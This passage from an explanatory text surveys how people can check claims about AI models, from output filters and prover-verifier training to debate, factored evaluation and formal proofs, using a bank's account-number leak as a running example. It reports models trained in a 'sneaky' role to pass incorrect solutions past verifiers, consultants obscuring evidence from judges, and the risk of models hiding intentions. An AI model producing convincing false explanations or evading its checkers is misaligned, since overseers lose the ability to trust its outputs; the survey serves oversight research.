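The bank could similarly add a filter that blocks every reply with five or more digits in a row. The officer can read the filter's few lines of code and confirm that no such reply reaches a customer, whatever the network does. The filter will also block some harmless replies, such as those with a phone number, and it won't catch an account number written in words or with spaces between the digits.

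To prevent those leaks too, the bank could replace the account numbers in its records with random codes before giving the records to the model. The model could then reveal an account number only if a customer typed one in. It could no longer tell customers their own account numbers, but the officer would only have to check the program that replaces the numbers and confirm that the model has no other access to them.

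### Training a model to write for its checkers

A supplier can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a language model only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

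The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, and trained it to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They trained the large model to convince the verifier, rewarding it for doing so with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. In each new round, they retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions of both kinds.

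By the end of training, contractors could judge the model's helpful solutions about as well as those it had written before training. The model also solved more problems than before, but fewer than the version trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the readable version solved about 60 per cent of problems and the other about 80 per cent.

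Contractors also got worse over successive rounds at catching errors in the sneaky solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have been flawed. If the result holds, a dishonest supplier could use the same training to produce more convincing false explanations, and a bank would miss this if it tested its officers only on honest solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for people might avoid the loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee tried this with small, older models. Their solver got 57.0 per cent of the test problems right, and its solutions were still right 56.9 per cent of the time after a second model rewrote them. A single model that they trained much as Kirchner and colleagues had got only 22.3 per cent right. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be partly because the single model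 had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

They noticed that the rewritten solutions became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people could check them more easily. The translator also rewrites the solver's wrong answers, which were 43 per cent of the total, so a reader still has to spot the mistakes.

Kim and Lee call the translator faithful because its final answer matched the solver's 99.8 per cent of the time, but the rewritten solution may not describe how the solver found the answer. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the solution is correct, but someone investigating why a model acted as it did needs the original reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues see an advantage in not training that reasoning to be readable, because doing so might encourage a model to hide its intentions.

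Both studies used problems with known answers, and the readers or verifiers judged one solution at a time. The results therefore don't show that this training would help an officer check a claim about every reply a model might give.

### Choosing a level of detail

A longer explanation takes more time to read, but a shorter one can leave more disagreements to investigate. In this invented example, the bank has three rule lists for its loan model. The officer reads one list, then spends 20 seconds reading each disagreement in a sample of 30,000 applications that nobody used to write the lists.

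| Rules | Agreement with the model | Disagreements to read | Total time at one minute per rule | Total time at ten seconds per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 900 | 310 minutes | 302 minutes |
| 40 | 99.5% | 150 | 90 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 200 | 99.95% | 15 | 205 minutes | 38 minutes |

An officer who needs a minute per rule finishes fastest with the 40-rule list, while a specialist who needs ten seconds per rule finishes fastest with the 200-rule list. The ten-rule list is slowest for both, although it looks the simplest.

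These times assume that the reader makes no mistakes. If she overlooks some of the violations among the disagreements, a larger sample can make up for it, as with audit transcripts. A mistake about the rules is harder to correct. Suppose she overlooks a rule that wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants, and the model refuses them too. She will never read these cases, because the list and the model agree on them. She could also read 150 randomly chosen applications on which they agree, which would take 50 minutes and give her about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrongful refusal.

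The bank can test officers with each list and choose the one they check fastest while staying within both error limits. A shorter list may help if officers mostly miss bad rules, but they probably need a longer one if most of their mistakes happen while reading hundreds of disagreements.

A list that disagrees with the model on even one input can't establish a claim about every input, such as the original account-number claim, no matter how detailed the list is. The bank needs either a stand-in for the model that never misses a possible violation or a simpler system, such as one that never gives the model the account numbers.

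## Splitting a long check into short ones

A supplier that can't make a check simpler may still be able to divide it into parts that each take the compliance officer a minute or two. Computer scientists have studied one way of doing this, the *interactive proof*, since the 1980s. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier asks questions about it that the prover can't predict. The verifier accepts the claim only if the answers pass its checks.

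Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She hides them, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. If the colours differ, the friend will always know. If they are the same, the friend can only guess, and has a 1/32 chance, about 3 per cent, of being right five times in a row. Five correct answers therefore give the woman good evidence that the colours differ, although she still can't see the difference.

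*How to Avoid Debate* sets out the standard definition, which has two requirements. An honest prover must be able to get true claims accepted, and no prover, however powerful, may get a false claim accepted except with a small probability. These requirements limit false rejection and false acceptance. But in the standard theory the verifier is a computer program, which, unlike a person, never misreads a line or gets tired.

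### A verifier who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues have a person act as the verifier and describe each check with two numbers. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. With the coloured balls, *q* is 0.5. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

A check is certain to help against a false claim only if the person does it properly and it exposes the fault, which has a probability of at least *c*(1 − *q*). The model assumes the worst about botched checks, so a false claim passes one round with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If the person accepts only when all *n* checks pass, the limits for the whole review are products:

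false acceptance ≤ [1 − *c*₁(1 − *q*)] × … × [1 − *c*ₙ(1 − *q*)]

true acceptance ≥ *c*₁ × … × *c*ₙ

The second formula assumes that an honest AI model always supplies the details the person asks for. If the model sometimes fails to supply them, each *c* has to be multiplied by the chance that it does.

In one of the paper's examples, *q* is 0.20, and *c* starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 each round as the person tires. The reviewer may accept at most 10 per cent of false claims and reject at most 20 per cent of true ones. A false claim passes the first round with probability at most 1 − 0.985 × 0.8, or 21.2 per cent, and the second with probability at most 21.28 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a probability of at most 4.5 per cent that it passes both.

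| Checks | False acceptance, at most | False rejection, at most | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 1.5% | No |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 8.2% | Yes |
| 11 | under 0.0001% | 19.9% | Yes |
| 12 | under 0.0001% | 22.0% | No |

Any review of 2 to 11 checks therefore meets both limits. Every extra check is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake, so a longer review is not necessarily safer. Under the bank's stricter limits of 5 per cent for each kind of error, only reviews of 2 or 3 checks would qualify.

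The person can decide when to stop as she goes by keeping a running score. The score starts at 1, and after each passed check she divides it by the highest chance that a false claim would have passed that check. If she wants at most a one in ten chance of accepting a false claim, she accepts once the score reaches 10 and rejects at the first failure. The limit holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a game that doesn't favour him has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding £10. In the example, the score is 4.7 after one passed check and 22 after two, so she accepts the claim after the second.

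The rounds don't have to be independent, but *q* and *c* must hold after every possible conversation, including one where the AI model's answers are accurate but easy to misread. A success rate averaged over many participants wouldn't establish that. Zhang and colleagues leave whoever applies their model to justify both numbers, and they say nobody has tested whether people can reliably carry out the proposed checks.

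### Effort, expertise and load

Splitting a check makes each part easier but also leaves less time for each. To compare these effects, Zhang and colleagues use the formula

*c* = *f*(effort, expertise) × e^(−load / *r*(expertise)).

The factor *f* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises or stays the same as the person spends more effort or has more expertise. The load is the cognitive load of that check. A higher load lowers *c*, but less steeply for an expert, because *r* grows with expertise. The formula is illustrative. Neither its shape nor its numbers were fitted to measurements of people, so it can't predict how reliable the bank's officer would be.

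One calculation shows how the two effects can work against each other. In it, a reviewer divides a fixed budget of effort equally among the checks. With 20 units of effort, reviews of two to four checks meet the 10 and 20 per cent limits. With 180 units, reviews of two to ten checks do. The minimum stays at two because extra effort mainly protects true claims from a tired reviewer's mistakes.

A second calculation compares splitting a check with doing it all at once. An AI model has multiplied two 20-by-20 tables of numbers, and a reviewer needs to check the answer. She can redo the whole multiplication or use a shortcut that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. She picks a random list of 20 zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second table and then by the first, and compares the result with the list multiplied by the model's answer. If any number in the model's answer is wrong, the two results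 differ at least half the time.

With the assumed loads, the reviewer redoes the whole multiplication correctly 93.8 per cent of the time, so she could accept a wrong answer 6.2 per cent of the time, above this example's limit of 5 per cent. With five rounds of the shortcut, she could accept a wrong answer 3.3 per cent of the time and would reject at most 8.9 per cent of correct answers, within the limit of 10 per cent. Four rounds accept too many wrong answers, and six reject too many correct ones. But if the load assigned to the full multiplication were half as large, redoing it would meet both limits too.

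### When splitting takes longer

The shortcut works because any error in the table, even in a single entry, shows up in half of the random checks. Most lists of requirements don't have this property. Suppose a conference schedule breaks exactly one of its 20 requirements. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 1/20 chance of finding the fault. If she picks from all 20 each time and never makes a mistake, she needs 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent, by the same arithmetic as in the bank's timing study. Checking each requirement once would find it for certain in at most 20. If each random check caught the fault half the time, she would need only five.

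Random draws also make true claims more likely to be rejected. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, and every mistake on a requirement that is met counts as a failure, a sound schedule passes all 59 checks only 30 per cent of the time. She could do much better by checking all 20 requirements once and rechecking any that seem to fail. If the second check is independent of the first, she accepts a schedule with one conflict about 4 per cent of the time and rejects a sound one less than 1 per cent of the time.

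Zhang and colleagues give a larger example, with 100 requirements and a reviewer who does each check correctly 90 per cent of the time. If she draws every check at random, 332 would have to pass to meet a 5 per cent limit on false acceptance, but she has time for only 20. If she draws only one check in five at random, and otherwise asks about whatever looks suspicious in the conversation, the number rises to 1,663. Her other questions may well find a fault sooner, but nobody knows how often they would, so passing them adds nothing to the guarantee.

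Splitting a large claim at random can therefore be worthwhile if the claim would have faults in many places were it false. *How to Avoid Debate* applies this to claims that rest on many human judgments, such as whether each passage of a long contract is acceptable. It calls a result robust if changing a small share ε of the judgments from right to wrong would not change the result.

One of its methods works in three steps:

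1. The AI model writes down every question it would put to a person, with the answer it expects, and sends a short digital fingerprint of the whole list. It can't change the list afterwards without changing the fingerprint.
2. The model gives a computer-checked proof that these answers lead to the claimed result.
3. A person answers a few questions drawn at random from the list, and rejects the claim if the model's answers are wrong.

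Suppose the result would still hold if 5 per cent of the answers were wrong. If it is false, more than 5 per cent of the listed answers must be wrong. Each randomly chosen question then has a probability above 1/20 of exposing a wrong answer, so 59 questions are again enough to keep the chance of missing them all below the 5 per cent limit. That number was wasteful for 20 requirements, but here it is the same whether the list has a thousand questions or a million. The number of human judgments grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the share of wrong answers the result can tolerate.

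When the result depends on every answer being right, the saving disappears. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single prover can work for every calculation of this kind, because the verifier may have to check every judgment. One question can still be enough if the judgments follow a simple enough mathematical formula, but few people would expect human opinions to follow one.

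### Asking a second model to find the fault

The organiser could also get help with the search from a *debate*, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. If one model wrongly argues that the schedule has no conflicts, the other can point to two sessions that clash, and the organiser then needs one check instead of 20.

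*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that splitting a check can work for very long arguments. The first model writes out every step, the second points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The proof assumes that both models can predict human judgments accurately, and that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument. A false claim is still accepted if the second model can't find the faulty step.

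The paper also covers judgments on which people often disagree. In its example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one of them, predicting that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the second model objects, the organiser asks a number of people. The first model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

The number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. It grows with the square of *K*, which measures how strongly a small shift in people's judgments can affect the final answer. With *K* equal to 1, the published procedure requires about 20 million judgments to settle one disputed step, or more than 100,000 hours at 20 seconds each. Even then, the wrong side could win up to 40 per cent of the time, so the organiser would have to repeat the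 debate to get a reliable verdict. The proof is about how the number of judgments grows, and a more careful analysis could probably reduce the number.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how much of the debate the judge has to read. For a calculation with about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits, each a single yes or no. Twenty identify the disputed step, and three give that step's result and its two inputs. This count assumes that the debaters are all-powerful and that the judge is a program that never makes a mistake. A person deciding whether a contract clause is fair would need to read much more than the three bits this judge needs to check a step.

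### Arguments that depend on every step

Real models may be unable to find a fault hidden in a long argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by letting the second model choose a step at random and penalising arguments for which random choice wouldn't work.

In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the relevant published papers are sound and support it. Suppose the first model lists two-thirds of the papers as meeting both conditions. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers actually do, so at least a quarter of the listed papers are listed wrongly. If the second model picks a listed paper at random, it has at least a one in four chance of exposing an error. With eleven picks, the chance of missing every error falls below 5 per cent.

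Now suppose the first model's argument is that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. A single error would reverse the majority, so the second model would have to check all 50. Under this protocol, it can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and the first model loses. Li and colleagues consider this rule natural for subjects that call for human judgment, since people should distrust an argument that fails if one opinion changes.

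The savings are larger when each part of an argument rests on further parts. With three levels and 99 papers under each item, the bottom level would have 970,299 items. If the first model claims a two-thirds majority at every level, a random path from top to bottom exposes an error with probability at least 1/4³, or one in 64. About 191 such paths, each ending in one human judgment, would keep the chance of accepting a false claim under 5 per cent if the people never erred. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without using some knowledge of how the human judgments are related.

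The compliance officer's original claim is of the sensitive kind, because a single leak would refute it. A supplier that defended it with a long list of separate judgments would lose under this protocol even if the claim were true.

### Showing each judge a single step

All these results assume that people can judge a step correctly, or at least predictably, when they see little else. Saunders and others at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested this assumption with *factored evaluation*, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument.

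An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the smaller claims. Some judges each saw one of the smaller claims with its quotations. Others saw the main claim and the smaller ones, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true. The researchers accepted an argument only if the judges considered every step likely to be valid.

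They analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with an average of 4.2 steps. At their best settings, the method accepted one of the 25 false claims (4 per cent) but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones (58 per cent). They found these settings afterwards by trying many on the same data, so the method would probably do worse on new arguments. With a more ordinary rule, which set aside the most doubtful quarter of judgments on each step and required confidence of at least 50 per cent from the rest, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

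Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so the arguments helped. But the experiment couldn't show that several small steps were better than one larger step, in which a judge saw the main claim with supporting and opposing quotations. With the best settings, judges were correct 69 per cent of the time on the divided arguments and 65 per cent on the undivided ones.

The high rate of false rejection is consistent with the product formula. If a valid step has an 80 per cent chance of satisfying its judges, an argument with four such steps survives 41 per cent of the time. In the experiment, 42 per cent of the true claims survived. Each divided argument also took about 32 separate judgments to check one claim about a single-page review that a person could have read in a few minutes.

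Judges made many mistakes because they couldn't see some of the evidence. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, whom the reviewer called "kids" and "brats" in the quotations. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but only remarks scattered through the review made that clear. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges overlooked missing evidence, and in eight, a step was still too complicated. True claims often failed because the evidence for them was indirect. A reviewer can make it obvious over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence.

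Ought expected larger arguments, better instructions and fuller rebuttals to improve the results. The error rates don't carry over to an audit, because the claims were about a short text and the experts who wrote the arguments also made mistakes. But an audit split into short checks would probably lose context in the same way. An officer who judges one reply at a time could approve two replies that each contain half of an account number.

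### People as judges of debates

Most people who use a language model are in a situation that researchers call *consultancy*, which is simpler than a debate. One model argues for an answer, and a judge who knows less asks it questions. Zhang and colleagues summarise experiments from Michael and others (2023), Khan and others (2024) and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which between them used people and language models as judges. Judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate when the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. When Michael and others used human consultants, many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring relevant evidence.

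Making the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time is a fair test for a bank that suspects its supplier of lying, though it may understate how useful an honest but fallible model would be. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* therefore includes versions in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, chooses which answer to defend. It also tests the judge alone, since a debate that beats consultancy could still be worse than no help. Its judges were all language models. As in the study by Khan and others, the models had not been trained to debate in front of the judge they faced, whereas the theory predicts accurate verdicts only after such training.

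Results from AI judges may not apply to people. A newer study's title states its main finding: *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The researchers gave their AI judges a belief to hold and told them to rely only on that belief and the debate. A person can also draw on experience, which they can't set aside on request.

Simulations by Zhang and colleagues suggest that questioning can go badly when the judge has no reliable check to run. One Claude model answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and a smaller Claude model questioned it. On a set of science questions, the smaller model accepted 15 per cent of the wrong first answers and 67 per cent of the right ones, counting only answers that stayed the same throughout. On a harder set, it accepted 32 per cent of the wrong ones and 25 per cent of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence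 that an answer was right. No people took part, but a compliance officer who asks sensible questions about a subject she doesn't understand may be in a similar position.

A model can also help a single judge by writing a critique, which is a list of possible faults. Zhang and colleagues report that another experiment, by Saunders and others in 2022, found that such critiques help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss. The judge still has to confirm each fault, but no longer has to search for it. If the critique lists no faults, the critic may still have missed some. If the critic finds 80 per cent of faults and the judge recognises 95 per cent of those, together they catch 76 per cent. Running the same critic five times may not help much, because it may overlook the same faults each time, whereas each new random draw gives another chance of finding them.

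### Which claims about a model can be split

Zhang and colleagues write that their guarantees may not be available for claims about how a program behaves on every input. Some claims about the bank's model are easier to divide.

| Claim | A small check | What happens when the officer splits it |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaks in fewer than one conversation in 1,000 | Read one conversation drawn at random | Several readers can share the 6,300 conversations |
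| The model has no access to account numbers | Inspect one route by which data reaches it | She has to inspect every route, but there may be only a few |
| The model never reveals an account number | Try one kind of message | Each kind still includes more messages than anyone can try |
| One part of the network suppresses account numbers | Disable that part and ask for a number | A second part may do the same job, so she also has to test combinations |

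The claim about a rate is easy to split because each conversation is short, a random draw has a known chance of finding a leak, and the verdict doesn't depend on any particular conversation. The number of checks depends on the rate in the claim, not on how many conversations the bank has. Splitting the work among several people lets them finish sooner, but the reading still takes 35 hours in total.

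A single open route makes the claim about access false, just as a single leak makes the claim that the model never leaks false. Random draws are therefore a poor way to check it. Splitting the check is still practical because an engineer can list every route, and the officer or a specialist can go through them all. The list has to be complete before the checks begin, since they won't cover any route the supplier leaves off.

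The supplier could split the claim about every message by language, length or subject, but each part would still be a claim about every message of that kind. The officer would have more questions to answer, and none would be easier. A random message has some chance of exposing a leak, but nobody knows how small that chance is, so she can't give *q* a value below 1. A debate would help if a second model could find a message that causes a leak. If it finds none, the officer learns only that this model couldn't find one.

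After a check is split, someone also has to check whether the smaller claims together support the main one. In one case from Ought's experiment, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. They seemed to support the main claim, and judges missed that the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history instead.

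The bank's supplier might similarly offer three small claims: account numbers reach the model only through the customer database, a program replaces them with random codes before the model sees them, and nothing turns the codes back into numbers. Different people could check each claim in an afternoon, and all three could be true. But the first would become false if a customer typed an account number into the chat. Someone would still have to notice that possibility, and the person checking the database would have no reason to look at the chat.

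## Properties no human can check directly

No one can check some claims directly, even after a supplier has simplified the explanation and split the check into short steps. One example is the claim that the bank's model never reveals an account number. The compliance officer needs to know why she can't check this claim before she decides what to do, because a remedy for one obstacle may not help with another. There may be more material than anyone could read in a lifetime, the network may use concepts she doesn't have, the question may be too hard even for a computer to answer, or people may never have agreed on what the claim means.

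### Opaque to whom

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a system as *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all its "epistemically relevant elements" (quoted in Zednik 2019, *Solving the Black Box Problem*). Zednik takes these elements to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain what the system does. The same model can therefore be opaque to the officer but not to an engineer, or opaque this year but not next.

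Humphreys calls a system *essentially* opaque to someone who could not possibly know all these elements. According to Zednik, what is possible depends on practical limits such as time, money and computing power, so better tools can make some systems no longer essentially opaque.

A course could teach the officer to read a network diagram, but no course would let her follow the model's arithmetic. At one operation per second, the roughly 20 billion operations behind a single word fragment would take her 634 years. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) traces the idea of this kind of opacity to Humphreys's earlier work on computer simulations, which have more relevant steps than a person can follow. Ten thousand people working day and night could finish the operations in about 23 days, but each would know only a tiny part of the calculation.

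An opaque model can still have properties that are easy to check. To check a filter that blocks long numbers, the officer can read its few lines of code without knowing anything about the network behind it. For each claim, she has to ask whether she can check it and, if not, which of the following responses would help.

| Response | Obstacle it can help with | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
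| A machine checks a proof and the officer reads only the claim | Too many steps | That the formal claim means what the bank intended |
| Accept a statistical limit | No proof about every message | That the model never leaks |
| Verify a weaker property | No proof of the full claim | That the model has no other kind of leak |
| Teach the officer new concepts | Concepts she lacks | That her concept matches the model's on unusual messages |
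| Rely on an AI checker tested on planted faults | Too much material, or concepts she lacks | That the checker finds faults unlike the planted ones |
| Decline to certify the model | None, but it avoids accepting a false claim | Whether the claim is true |

### The four-colour theorem

In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match, but their proof had too many steps for a person to check. They reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases, which a supercomputer took more than a month to check. Duede and Davey (2024) note in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that nobody has yet found a proof that a person can check without a computer.

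The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that this was a new kind of mathematics. Anyone who accepts the theorem has to assume that carefully written programs reliably give true answers. That assumption is a claim about equipment, like the claim that a thermometer works, and pure reasoning can't establish it. He concluded that people do know the theorem is true, but partly by experiment.

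Tyler Burge disagreed, comparing the computer to a mathematician's memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a result can use it later without first testing her memory, as long as she has no reason to doubt it. Appel and Haken could likewise rely on their program, because it did what they would have done, only faster, and they could say at any moment which case it was checking and how. Burge contrasted this with a genius whose reasoning nobody can follow. A long record of being right gives other people a reason to believe the genius, but it doesn't give them the reasoning.

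Duede and Davey agree with Burge and apply his contrast to neural networks. They imagine a network that has learned from examples to recognise which maps need only four colours and has never made a mistake in tests. If it approved all 1,834 cases, mathematicians would still be in the same position as people listening to the genius, because nobody would know what method it had used. But if an opaque network writes out a proof, and a program whose workings people understand checks every step, mathematicians can know the theorem is true even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

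The officer can leave open whether such knowledge is experimental and still use Tymoczko's objection. For any automatic check, she can ask how often the checking program accepts a bad proof.

### What the officer still has to read

The user of a proof assistant such as Lean writes the definitions, the claim and the proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from fixed rules. Nobody has to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a similar program, Coq, to check the four-colour theorem, including the parts that Appel and Haken had argued by hand.

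If the bank's supplier offered such a proof about its model, the officer or a specialist would still have to check:

- the formal claim, and every definition it uses
- the assumptions behind the proof, because authors can add their own or leave a step unfinished
- that the network in the proof is the one the bank will run, with the same weights and the same rounding of numbers
- that the kernel and the computer running it are reliable, which one group can test on behalf of everyone.

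Suppose the proof has a million lines, and the claim and its definitions take up 300. At two minutes a line, the officer would need ten hours to check the claim and definitions, while reading the whole proof would take about 20 years of full-time work.

Most of the remaining risk lies in those 300 lines. Suppose the formal claim is that no reply contains eight consecutive digits matching an entry in the accounts table. A model can satisfy this claim and still reveal an account number by putting a space after the fourth digit or splitting the number across two replies.

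A formal claim can also be trivially true. Suppose it covers every message in a set called "allowed", but a typo has left that set empty. Every model then satisfies the claim, because there is no message on which it could fail. Conventions can cause similar problems. Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so if a claim defines the leak rate as leaks divided by conversations, a model with no recorded conversations has a leak rate of zero.

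The bank can catch some of these mistakes by testing the formal claim on models that are known to leak, since it should be false for all of them. It can also ask a specialist who hasn't seen the original claim to translate the formal one back into English, then compare the translation with the original.

A dishonest or merely persistent supplier makes the problem worse. Nobody can prove that a leaking model never leaks, so any valid proof about one must be for a claim that does not rule out the leak. If the supplier keeps rewording the claim until a proof succeeds, the bank's false acceptance rate becomes the rate at which the officer overlooks the gap in the wording. If she overlooks one gap in five, the bank will accept one in five leaking models, even though every proof is correct.

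The same division of labour applies when a language model writes a mathematical proof in Lean. A mathematician can accept the theorem without trusting the model if she confirms that the formal statement is the theorem she cares about. But this verifies only the model's output. Even many correct proofs would not establish that the model's next argument is right or that the model keeps account numbers secret.

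### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a three-part method for proving claims about what AI systems do in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, in a form that people can audit. They argue that testing can't cover situations nobody has thought of, and that one failure of a very powerful system could be catastrophic.

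Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about the symbols in a model of the world, not the world itself. Nobody has an exact model of how people or living cells behave, and nobody can measure their current state precisely enough to use one. He therefore doesn't expect strong proofs about most of the harms people fear from AI.

Both sides accept that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. One possible answer to Dickson is a cautious world model that allows for everything its builders are unsure about. But if it allows for anything a person might do, few guarantees may be provable.

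The bank's engineers could describe exactly which programs can read the accounts table, and might then prove that no number reaches the chat unless the account's owner has logged in. But they can't describe every way a fraudster could talk a customer into giving away her password, so the proof wouldn't establish that only owners learn their numbers. It would still be useful because it would rule out the leaks that the bank itself could cause.

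### Questions that are hard for any computer

A machine can check a proof only after a person or a machine has found one. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, define neural network verification as deciding whether a property holds for every input in a given set, and note that the problem is NP-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems, including many kinds of scheduling, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

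In a common type of network, each artificial neuron passes on a positive signal and blocks a negative one. Once it is fixed which neurons pass their signals on, the network becomes a simple formula that a computer can check quickly. But 300 neurons have 2^300 possible patterns, or about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one. Modern verifiers skip most of them by calculating limits on each neuron's signal. For example, if a neuron's signal is positive for every input in the set, the verifier can ignore all patterns in which that neuron blocks its signal. Refaeli and colleagues report rapid progress with such methods.

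NP-hardness means that the supplier can't count on a method that is fast for every network, though the bank's particular network may still be easy to verify. One sensible design is a verifier that can return "don't know". In a reply to a comment on his essay *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan imagines transparency tools that return "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know", and he sees the open question as how often they would have to return "don't know".

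Restricting a network's structure can make some questions much easier to answer. Refaeli and colleagues study the search for the smallest set of input features that guarantees a classifier's answer. For an ordinary network, this can require solving exponentially many verification problems, each of them NP-hard. If the network instead adds up separate scores for each feature, such as income and age, the number of problems grows only in proportion to the number of features. But they prove that the search becomes as hard as in the general case once small groups of features can interact.

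They avoid it either by allowing only sparse interactions or by demanding a stronger guarantee, which a computer can check one part at a time. This guarantee is sometimes unavailable even though the classifier's answer never changes, because assuming the worst for each part separately is too pessimistic, as in the shortest proof by Gross and colleagues.

Considering only messages that a real customer might send could make the officer's problem harder. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) shows how this kind of restriction can add difficulty, using a small decision tree that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. A computer can quickly find a set of pixels that guarantees the tree's answer for every possible image. To find a set that only has to work for realistic images, it also needs a program that recognises realistic images, which may have to be a neural network.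 The task then becomes NP-hard, although the tree hasn't changed.

Amir and colleagues describe a proposal by Barceló and others to call a model interpretable if a computer can explain its decisions efficiently. Decision trees meet that standard better than neural networks do for several kinds of explanation. The standard doesn't measure how hard a model is for people to verify, because a computer can quickly produce an explanation from a tree too large for any person to use.

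When the supplier can't get a proof, the officer can accept a weaker claim. If she reads *N* randomly chosen conversations and finds no leak, she can accept an upper limit of about 3/*N* on the leak rate. She can also verify the filter. Neither check establishes that the model never leaks, so the bank should not tell customers that it never does.

### Does anyone understand a laptop?

An organisation may also be able to understand a network that no one person could. In the replies to Filan's essay, the commenter who doubted that anyone had the resources to understand large networks compared them to laptops. He had a lot of training in computer science but didn't think he understood how a laptop works. Engineers design laptops to be understandable, and teachers have put great effort into explaining them, but neural networks have neither advantage.

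Filan replied that he was asking only for developers to understand their own systems, which laptop makers seem to manage. The commenter said he would be shocked if anyone could explain how a laptop loads a website, down to the individual logic gates. Filan thought people needed to understand only the medium-sized parts and how they fit together, and that no one person had to understand them all. He suggested that in a laptop, they could treat whatever they don't understand about a part as a small random error rate.

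The commenter then dropped the example, since he had only meant to convey that the task is hard. When another participant pointed out that engineers had come to understand laptops over years of developing them, the commenter distinguished two plans. In the first, developers would build small modules, understand each one and combine them into larger ones, as laptop makers do. He accepted that this would work but thought it would produce less competitive systems. In the second, they would train a whole network at once and then try to understand it, which he compared to studying a laptop that had fallen out of the sky. He also suggested a compromise, in which developers train a moderately capable network, study its modules and reuse them in a more capable one.

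The bank's officer can rely on other people's understanding if each team checks its own part and someone checks how the parts fit together. Treating the rest as random error is reasonable for a laptop, because a faulty gate is no more likely to fail at the worst moment than at any other. It is riskier for a model whose customers search for messages that make it fail.

They also disagreed about how the work grows with network size. The commenter thought human labour would grow in proportion to size at best, and probably faster, because modules are hard to recognise and every simplified description of one leaves something out. Filan answered that the cost of training also grows faster than size. He roughly estimated, from a paper on how language models improve with scale, that it rises as the number of parameters to the power 1.6. The commenter found this reasonable.

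On that estimate, a network ten times as large costs about 40 times as much to train. If the labour needed to understand it grows tenfold, the ratio of labour to training cost falls to a quarter of what it was. If labour grows with the square of the network's size, it rises a hundredfold, and the ratio becomes two and a half times what it was. So the two could agree that effort grows faster than size and still disagree about whether it becomes unaffordable.

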